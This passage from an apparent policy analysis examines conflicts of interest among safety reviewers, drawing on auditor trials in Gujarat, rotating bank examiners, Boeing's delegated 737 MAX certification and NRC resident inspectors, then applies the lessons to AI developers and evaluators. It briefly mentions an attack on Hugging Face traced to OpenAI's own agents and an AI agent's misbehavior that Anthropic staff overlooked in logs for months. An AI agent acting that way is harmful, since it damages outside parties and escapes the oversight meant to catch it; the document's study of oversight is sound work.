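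A reviewer who charges for the work also wants repeat business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team rated complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business. The other found that an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

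Some companies can even choose their regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, an American mortgage lender. After its regulators increased their scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticized some types of loan, Countrywide changed its legal form in 2007 and so moved to a different regulator.

Friendship and a shared outlook can influence a reviewer's judgement without the reviewer intending it. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to a developer's staff, and resident inspectors at nuclear plants run a similar risk. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. In AI, reviewers and developers often have similar training and may have worked together.

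Reviewers may also rely on the company's data and its framing of questions. Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, in which the lowest answer offered was "<50%", could have misled even a reviewer who had no wish to please the company. Reviewers who are employees may have helped choose the framing. Embedded evaluators are less likely to share the assumptions behind it, at least when they arrive.

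| Channel | Internal safety team | Outside reviewer | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and career | Strong, since the developer sets pay and promotion | Mainly the hope of a later job, or equity | The same, with more chances to meet future managers |
| Continued access | Management can move people off a project | Strong, since the developer can refuse the next review | Strong, since the developer can end the placement |
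| Repeat business | Does not apply | Strong if the developer pays | Strong if the developer pays |
| Friendship and shared outlook | Strong | Weak at a distance | Grows with the length of the stay |
| The company's framing and data | Staff can check the data but may share the framing | Strong | Weaker, if access is broad |

### The price of an honest report

In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published a model of an organization in which a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal, and the supervisor and agent can make a private deal. In a simplified version, a reviewer has found a fault, can prove it, and must decide whether to report it. Reporting brings a reward *s*, which could be a bonus or professional credit. The company gains *D* if the fault stays hidden, perhaps because it avoids delaying a launch, and would spend up to that much on favors. Favors lose value on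 the way, because the company can't openly write a check, so only a share *k* reaches the reviewer. Hiding the fault is therefore worth up to *kD* to the reviewer, who reports it if

*s* ≥ *kD*

Suppose hiding a fault is worth $10 million to the company. If the reviewer arrived last week, the company might be able to pass on 1% of that to the reviewer, so a reward of $100,000 would be enough to keep the reviewer honest. Two years later, the share might be 5%, and the reward would have to be $500,000.

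Long acquaintance makes it easier for a company to influence a reviewer with favors. The company doesn't know what a new reviewer wants, and an open offer could end in scandal. After two years, managers know who would like a research post, a joint paper or an early look at the next model. The reviewer has seen that the company rewards friendly reviewers, so nobody needs to spell out a deal. The favors also look like ordinary courtesy, so it is hard to prove they were meant to influence the review.

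If someone might later check the reviewer's work, hiding a fault becomes riskier. Let *p* be the probability that a check exposes the reviewer, and *F* the resulting loss, such as a ruined reputation. The condition becomes

*s* ≥ *kD* − *pF*

If the two-year reviewer has a 20% chance of being exposed for dishonesty and would then lose $1 million, the reward needed to keep them honest falls from $500,000 to $300,000. Checks matter more as the stakes rise, because rewards can't rise as fast. If avoiding a launch delay saves the company $1 billion, passing on even a thousandth of that gives the reviewer $1 million.

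The company can also make its deal earlier. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. Suppose that an inspection has a 10% chance of finding a fault and costs the reviewer $20,000 in effort. With the reward at $500,000, a reviewer who inspects can expect to gain 10% of that minus the effort, or $30,000. The company would lose an expected $1 million from the inspection, and at 5% it can pass on $50,000 to prevent it. The reviewer does better by not looking, although the reward is large enough to make the same reviewer report any fault already found. If *q* is the chance of finding a fault and *c* the cost of looking, the reward now has to satisfy

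*s* ≥ *kD* + *c*/*q*

which in this example means $700,000. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which corresponds to a small *c*/*q*. Reviews of frontier models are expensive, and serious faults may be rare, so *c*/*q* is probably large. Not looking is also easier to excuse than hiding something. A reviewer who accepts a narrow scope to keep the relationship pleasant has hidden nothing, but the company benefits all the same.

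The model treats the company as a single actor, although some engineers may badly want the reviewer to report the fault. It leaves out conscience, though people do report faults even when they suffer greatly for it. It also assumes clear proof, whereas much of a safety review is judging how worrying a piece of evidence is.

Closeness can lead a reviewer to sincerely agree with the developer. A reviewer who has spent two years among a developer's engineers may see an alarming transcript as a familiar quirk because everyone in the office does. This reviewer isn't hiding anything, so a larger reward for reporting won't change what they report, and the threat of punishment will do so only if it makes them look again. A second reviewer who thinks differently might help.

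### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested in a randomized trial whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors already had to be recertified every two years, could lose their license for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

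Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This gap suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered all 473 factories of the relevant type in two industrial regions and ran through the audits for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the factories for a new system with four parts:

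- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned to measure the same pollutants at the same spots for a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

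The other 240 factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

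Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some firms audited factories in both groups during the same year, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the market rate, which was less than the 26,000 rupees or so that the researchers estimated honest measurement added to auditors' costs.

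Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

The trial shows that dependence on the client was distorting the reports, and that much of the problem can be fixed without finding more honest auditors. It doesn't show which of the four parts reduced the distortion, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. Some false reporting also continued. For soot and dust, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings just below the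 limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can repeat a chimney measurement days later with the same instrument, but two competent, honest reviewers can disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate.

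### Bank examiners who took turns

Bank supervision involves more judgment, and the bank doesn't hire the examiner. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners began taking turns examining most American banks with a state charter, every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The federal examiners came from the Federal Reserve or from the agency that insures deposits. Examiners rated each bank's safety from 1 (best) to 5. Because a fixed schedule determined who examined a bank, Agarwal and colleagues could use examinations from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank under the same rules. Only banks rated 1 or 2 could stay in the rotation, so the comparison began with banks that looked healthy.

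Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, and state examiners issued the rest. State examiners partly reversed this by issuing 55% of the upgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the rating for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Differences in ratings alone can't show whether state examiners were too soft or federal ones too tough, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks on which federal examiners had been much tougher than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with about a 40% higher likelihood. Banks' lending did not grow more slowly during federal periods, so federal strictness does not seem to have restricted credit, at least in the short run. Both findings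 suggest that state examiners were too lenient, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that they don't prove causation. In the 2013 manuscript, they wrote that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* they wrote only that it may.

In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues named capture by the industry as one cause of the leniency. But by 2013 they had found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that might hire them. Using online résumés to trace examiners' careers, they found that states where more examiners moved on to jobs in finance were less lenient, which they take to mean that banks hire good examiners. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were also stricter.

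The local economy had the largest effect. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings grew by about half. State examiners apparently did not want to damage banks that provided local jobs and loans. Loyalty contributed to their leniency, as did a lack of skill and money, and a ban on taking jobs at banks would not have addressed either cause. An AI evaluator who believes a developer's success is good for the world, or for the country, could go easy on it for similar reasons.

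The study does not settle whether fees made state examiners more lenient. States charge banks for supervision in proportion to their size, while the two federal agencies charge nothing for examinations. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks, which is consistent with wanting to keep the fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, and either could explain the leniency.

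### Outsiders have biases too

A reviewer independent of the company can still be biased. An organization that exists to warn about dangerous AI may attract more attention and donations when it finds danger, and it may recruit people who expect to find it. Tirole's model assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. Within that limit, a safety reviewer can still exaggerate by building a report around the worst of a thousand transcripts. Rewarding reviewers for reporting faults would then encourage exaggeration as well as honesty.

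Outside reviewers can also favor the developer in order to keep their access. In its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's conclusion each time but criticized much of the evidence. That looks like fair-minded reviewing, but a reviewer afraid of losing access might write much the same thing. The text of the reviews isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though METR did publish criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid.

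This reply weakens the claim that outsiders are reliable, but the choice of reviewer still matters, because different reviewers have different biases and a developer that uses only its own staff gets only one kind. Agreement between people who want opposite things is more convincing than agreement between colleagues. When reviewers disagree, someone has to compare their findings with a measurement that neither side controls, such as the back-checks in Gujarat. In banking, what later happened to the banks provided some of that evidence. Reviewers of AI systems can rarely wait for such evidence, because the outcomes they worry about most are rare and might be catastrophic.

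### Remedies and what they cost in knowledge

Rotation replaces reviewers before they grow too close to the company, but it does little if the company still chooses the replacement. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a factory, and the next firm wanted the factory's business just as much.

Rotation also loses what reviewers have learned about a company's systems, and the evaluation organization needs enough qualified people to replace them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex settings, such as financial auditing, where a newcomer has to learn the client's books. An evaluation organization could stagger its rotations so that new reviewers always overlap with some who know the systems.

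Alternating between two review organizations may also make reviews more lenient. Before the 1994 law took full effect, federal and state examiners reviewed many state-chartered banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered ones and found that the state-chartered banks' ratings became more favorable once the examiners began to take turns. The federal examiners, who were tougher, now came half as often. Banks also seem to have adjusted their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit. A developer that alternated between a strict evaluator and a friendly one would probably make similar adjustments before the strict one's reviews.

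Under pooled payment, a common fund, to which all developers might contribute, pays the reviewers, so a company can't reward a reviewer through fees or threaten to withhold them. But someone has to set the fee in advance. The researchers in Gujarat could work from the regulator's standard charges for taking samples, but nobody has a comparable price list for examining a frontier model. If the fee is too low, reviewers will skimp. A flat fee also gives them no reason to spend another month following up an odd finding.

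If a third party assigns the reviewer, the company can't shop around for a lenient one, and the reviewer gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But the third party has to know which reviewers are competent for which work. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of certified firms could do the same standardized job. Few organizations can review a frontier developer, and one may know a particular company's systems far better than the others do. A random draw would often pass over that organization. The third party could instead choose among the qualified organizations, but it would then become a target for lobbying.

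Cooling-off periods make reviewers wait before they join a company they have reviewed, or one of its competitors. According to Charnock and colleagues, rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing already require them. The wait makes a future job less useful as a reward for a lenient review, but it also makes reviewing less attractive to people with good prospects elsewhere, who tend to have the most useful skills. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that banks hire the better examiners, a long wait could leave the reviewing organization with weaker reviewers.

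Reviewers can disclose their ties to a developer and lose almost no knowledge of its work. Before accepting a client and every year afterwards, American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't change what the reviewer stands to gain.

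Back-checks raise *p*, the chance that someone exposes a dishonest reviewer, and they are the only one of these remedies that could also catch a reviewer who sincerely agrees with the company or one who exaggerates. But the second reviewer has to see much of what the first one saw, so the developer must reveal its secrets to more people and its staff must answer the same questions again. A less demanding version would have a second team rerun only a random sample of the first team's tests and read a random sample of its transcripts. Like Gujarat's accuracy pay, it should reward reviewers whose findings match the check, whether or not those findings favor the developer.

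## Aircraft certification by Boeing's own employees and the 737 MAX

American aviation has relied for decades on reviewers who work for the company they review. Before airlines can fly a new model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that its design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's engineers judge much of it on the agency's behalf. Boeing's engineers did this for the 737 MAX, which entered service in May 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators later obtained Boeing's emails and test records, so the public knows in unusual detail what the company's reviewers knew and how little of it reached the FAA.

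### How the FAA delegates certification

Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 44702(d)) allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private persons. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, the FAA has used delegation for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same.

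Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were consultants who could work for any client, but each had a regular contact at the FAA. An engineer who served under both this system and its successor told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped judging as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

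The FAA created the successor program, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005 and fully implemented it in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing, as an experienced manufacturer, could appoint the members of its unit with little FAA involvement. It paid and supervised about 1,500 of these reviewers, then officially called "authorized representatives". Company managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA received.

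The FAA had good reasons to delegate certification work. Aircraft had become more complex, manufacturers' engineers knew them best, and the agency was short of staff. It meant to leave well-understood, low-risk work to the companies and concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated most of the work, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

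The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was small. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), puts the office's staff at 45, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 delegated reviewers. Only six of the engineers were senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 people in 2020, and *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) gives 47. The engineers also had to review whatever the FAA had not delegated.

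### How the flight-control software changed

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing didn't have to reassess parts that the new design didn't affect. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money.

The MAX had larger engines, which made its nose tend to pitch up in some maneuvers. Boeing dealt with this by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

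Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behavior near a stall, when the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended the software to low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said this changed MCAS from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

Boeing's reviewers had reason to worry both before and after this change. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The company recorded the slow reaction in an internal document in 2015 and kept it in through several updates until 2018. Several delegated reviewers knew about it but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required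 them to.

In 2013, Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, speed trim. A delegated reviewer agreed. Boeing later told the House committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that, according to the record, the name was to be used only inside the company. But they conceded that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing had called MCAS new in some of the material it gave the FAA.

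In December 2015 a delegated reviewer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. They largely dismissed the question, and it never reached the FAA.

On the morning of March 30, 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved the low-speed redesign. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The official, who had not heard about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

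That June, a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft because MCAS kept reactivating. Another delegated reviewer questioned this. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, and again nobody told the FAA.

Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks (32%) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. The committee took these figures from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA at first kept the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated those to Boeing as well.

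The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's formal safety assessment covered only an earlier version of MCAS, which worked only at high speed. Boeing saw no need to update the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also judged that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the pilots would correct the aircraft's trim each time. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis behind these judgments, too late to influence the design.

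Some FAA staff did know about the redesign:

| Group | Role in certification | What it knew of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test pilots in Seattle | Took part in the certification test flights | Knew, because it affected their tests, but did not tell other FAA offices |
| FAA's Boeing oversight office | Supervised Boeing's delegated reviewers | Did not know until after the first crash |
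| FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group | Handled requirements for pilot training | Did not know until after the first crash |

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other aviation authorities had done so.

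### Pressure on Boeing's reviewers

In November 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated reviewers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The public learned of the survey because a whistleblower gave it to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the committee that they had known about the results but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

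The House committee described the 39% of surveyed reviewers once as having experienced pressure and once as having perceived potential pressure. The second wording is weaker and could include reviewers who had only seen a risk of pressure. The survey also doesn't connect the pressure to any decision about MCAS. The committee said the reviewers stayed silent about MCAS because no rule required them to speak up and colleagues had explained their concerns away.

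Boeing's procedures discouraged direct contact with the FAA. Reviewers first had to try to solve problems within the Boeing unit. They could contact FAA engineers directly only for help understanding a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Employees had no obvious way to raise doubts about the design in confidence.

Boeing had already agreed in 2015 to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. Investigators had found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The agreement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit from advocating for the company.

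The FAA's own staff felt pressure from the industry too. In a survey from late 2019 to early 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service said external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

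### Whether delegation or its supervision failed

The inquiries agreed on most of the facts but not on how much to blame delegation. The House committee's staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, and attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

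The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more favorable to delegation. It found that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The review's members believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

In February 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. It blamed weak guidance, poor communication and poor management of oversight. It also found that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the rules did not prevent unit members from having conflicting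 duties.

The FAA's handling of Boeing's 787 suggests that keeping more decisions inside the agency would not have been enough. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which approved batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft caught fire or gave off smoke, and the FAA grounded the 787. It later required the kind of enclosure its engineer had recommended. The agency also failed internally on the MAX, when FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell their colleagues.

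Poor supervision explains much of what happened, but delegation contributed to that poor supervision. It put company managers between the reviewers and the FAA, which created some of the communication problems that the inquiries criticized. It also took FAA engineers away from the detailed work in which they would have learned about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance, "due to lack of involvement".

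In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, FAA staff unions objected to a plan to move engineers from early reviews to audits after certification. They argued that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' work, but nobody at the FAA caught the flaw in the MAX after certification until an aircraft had crashed.

A single failed certification can't show that delegation usually fails. The House committee studied only Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that the FAA does not appear to let many companies accept their own certification plans, as it let Boeing do, so other units may work better. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, but this is weak evidence for ODA because the FAA had approved most of the aircraft types they were flying before it fully implemented ODA in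 2009.

### Reforms since 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's delegated unit and to assign its own specialists to advise the unit. The law prohibits managers from interfering with members' work. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave, such as Boeing's four-second reaction time.

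In February 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure on unit members or interference with their work, according to HSToday. The new law allows larger penalties.

The act also created an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety culture and delegated units. One of its members told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress had not asked it to investigate particular incidents. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. By then, Boeing had reorganized the management of its unit. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) reproduces the panel's conclusion that the reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation. Managers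 could still punish a reviewer through salary or through the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. Some interviewees also doubted that they could report safety concerns without repercussions. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused exit broke off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not replaced four bolts after a repair. Nobody died. The FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Its administrator at the time, Mike Whitaker, said the agency would explore having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections and quality system. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight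 limited its ability to find and resolve production problems at Boeing, and that the agency was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories.

The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing them in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. In October it raised the production cap to 42 aircraft a month. Alternating also lets the FAA check Boeing's reviewers, who are probably too lenient if they reject noticeably fewer aircraft than the FAA's inspectors do. Comparing ratings exposed lenient state bank examiners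 in the same way.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers

OpenAI has invited the comparison with aviation by making safety cases its goal. The 737 MAX shows how such a document can go wrong, because Boeing's safety assessment described a version of MCAS that no longer existed. A safety case written for one checkpoint can go out of date in the same way if the developer trains the model further or gives its agents new permissions. After every such change, someone should check which conclusions still hold, and the developer should tell outside reviewers about the change at the same time as its own.

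Boeing's reviewers had the access and know-how that outside reviewers of AI usually lack. Some of them asked the right questions about the single sensor and the repeated activations, but colleagues answered them, and no rule required the reviewers to go further. If a government authorized AI companies' employees to make findings on its behalf, it should require them to report serious doubts even when the company has broken no rule, and let them speak to the regulator without going through a manager. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's main technical contact shows that talking to outsiders can be risky even for employees whose job includes it.

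Boeing assumed in its safety argument that pilots would react quickly, but its own simulator test suggested that they might not. Developers make a similar assumption when they rely on staff to notice an alarm and stop an AI agent before it does harm. Reviewers can test this by triggering alarms without warning and measuring how long staff take to respond. Such a test at OpenAI before July 2026 might have shown how slowly the company would trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

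The FAA also had several offices that each saw part of the aircraft, but no office assessed the aircraft as a whole. The same could happen at OpenAI if its four outside evaluation organizations each examine a different area and confidentiality rules stop them from sharing their findings. One of them, or a government body, should be able to see all the findings.

A government that relied on companies' reviewers would also need enough experts of its own to check them. The FAA had one engineer for every 60 Boeing reviewers, so it could not follow Boeing's work closely, and its engineers learned less as they took part less. Agencies overseeing AI would find it even harder to catch up, because much of the know-how exists only inside a few companies.

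### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that Boeing's reviewers judged compliance with detailed federal rules that engineers had developed over decades, while AI has no comparable agreed technical standards. A delegated AI reviewer would largely apply thresholds that the developer wrote and could change, as Anthropic changed its wording on biological weapons. Even an honest reviewer's approval could therefore give the public little assurance.

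But standards were not enough to make the 737 MAX safe. The aircraft went through the established process, and Boeing's staff repeatedly treated concerns as settled when they found no violation. Hart warned that as systems become more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every situation, so a compliant aircraft is not necessarily safe. This applies even more to AI models, whose developers often discover new abilities only after training. AI reviewers will need standards, but they will also need the freedom to raise concerns about a model that meets every requirement.

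The FAA can also refuse a certificate, ground a fleet and take back delegated authority, and it has done all three to Boeing or other manufacturers. The US government has less formal power over AI models, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. If a government does not certify models, it has little authority to delegate, and a company's reviewers would have no outside authority behind them.

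AI development is also much faster than aircraft development. Boeing applied for certification of the MAX in June 2012 and received it nearly five years later. METR recorded its view of Claude Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. If engineers at Boeing and the FAA lost track of a software change over five years, reviewers of a model that changes every few weeks can easily do the same. This speed favors having reviewers inside the company, where they can hear about changes as they happen, but it also gives a regulator less time to check what those reviewers approve.

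Aviation failures are also easier to see than AI failures. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and investigators publish what they find. Even so, the FAA grounded the MAX only after a second crash. An AI agent's misbehavior may leave no trace outside the company's own logs, and Anthropic's staff overlooked one incident in their logs for months. A government that delegated AI review to developers' employees could therefore take much longer to learn that the reviewers had missed something.

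Under the older aviation system, FAA designees held personal appointments, which consultants could take from one client to the next. This gave designees a reason to protect their reputation for honest judgment, even if that meant opposing an employer. AI safety reviewers have no comparable license. Until they do, the developer that employs them has more influence over their careers than any outside body.

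## Government inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and banks

Boeing's delegated reviewers worked inside the company and were paid by it. The officials who inspect American nuclear plants and large banks also work inside the companies they review, but they answer to a regulator. Regulators have stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978 and at national banks since 1986, so there is a long record of how well this arrangement works.

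### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. Its inspectors used to travel to the plants from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Is It Working*, an early review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. In June 1974 regulators began a trial in which two inspectors covered four reactor sites from nearby. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and sent out the first 20 resident inspectors the next year. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the program, and by 1981 every operating plant had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

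The NRC originally planned for one inspector at each site. In an early paper on the program, it acknowledged that an inspector working alone might lose objectivity. It chose experienced people, limited how long they could stay and had them talk to regional supervisors often, but it considered a second resident inspector the best protection. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, a site with one or two reactors has two resident inspectors and a site with three reactors has three.

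Resident inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from plant employees, according to the NRC. Inspectors at each site must also spend at least 50 hours a year checking the plant at night, on weekends or on holidays, at times staff can't easily predict.

Federal regulation requires nuclear plants to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). Inspectors must still show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. Plant employees may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC included the comparison with employees because commenters on the draft rule suggested it. AI evaluators now ask for almost the same thing, which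 they call "employee-like access".

The NRC also tries to keep residents from growing too close to the plant. It discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, each resident spends at least one week a year inspecting another site. Regional managers talk to their residents several times a week and assess their objectivity every year. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism". The limit on a resident's time at one plant was seven years in 2022 and is now ten.

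### How a finding becomes a penalty

If a resident inspector sees that a backup pump has failed a test, the inspector tells the plant's operators, who have to fix it, and reports the failure to a supervisor in the regional office. The inspector and supervisor decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is minor, the inspector passes it to the company and normally leaves it out of the inspection report. Inspectors may not keep their own tally of minor problems.

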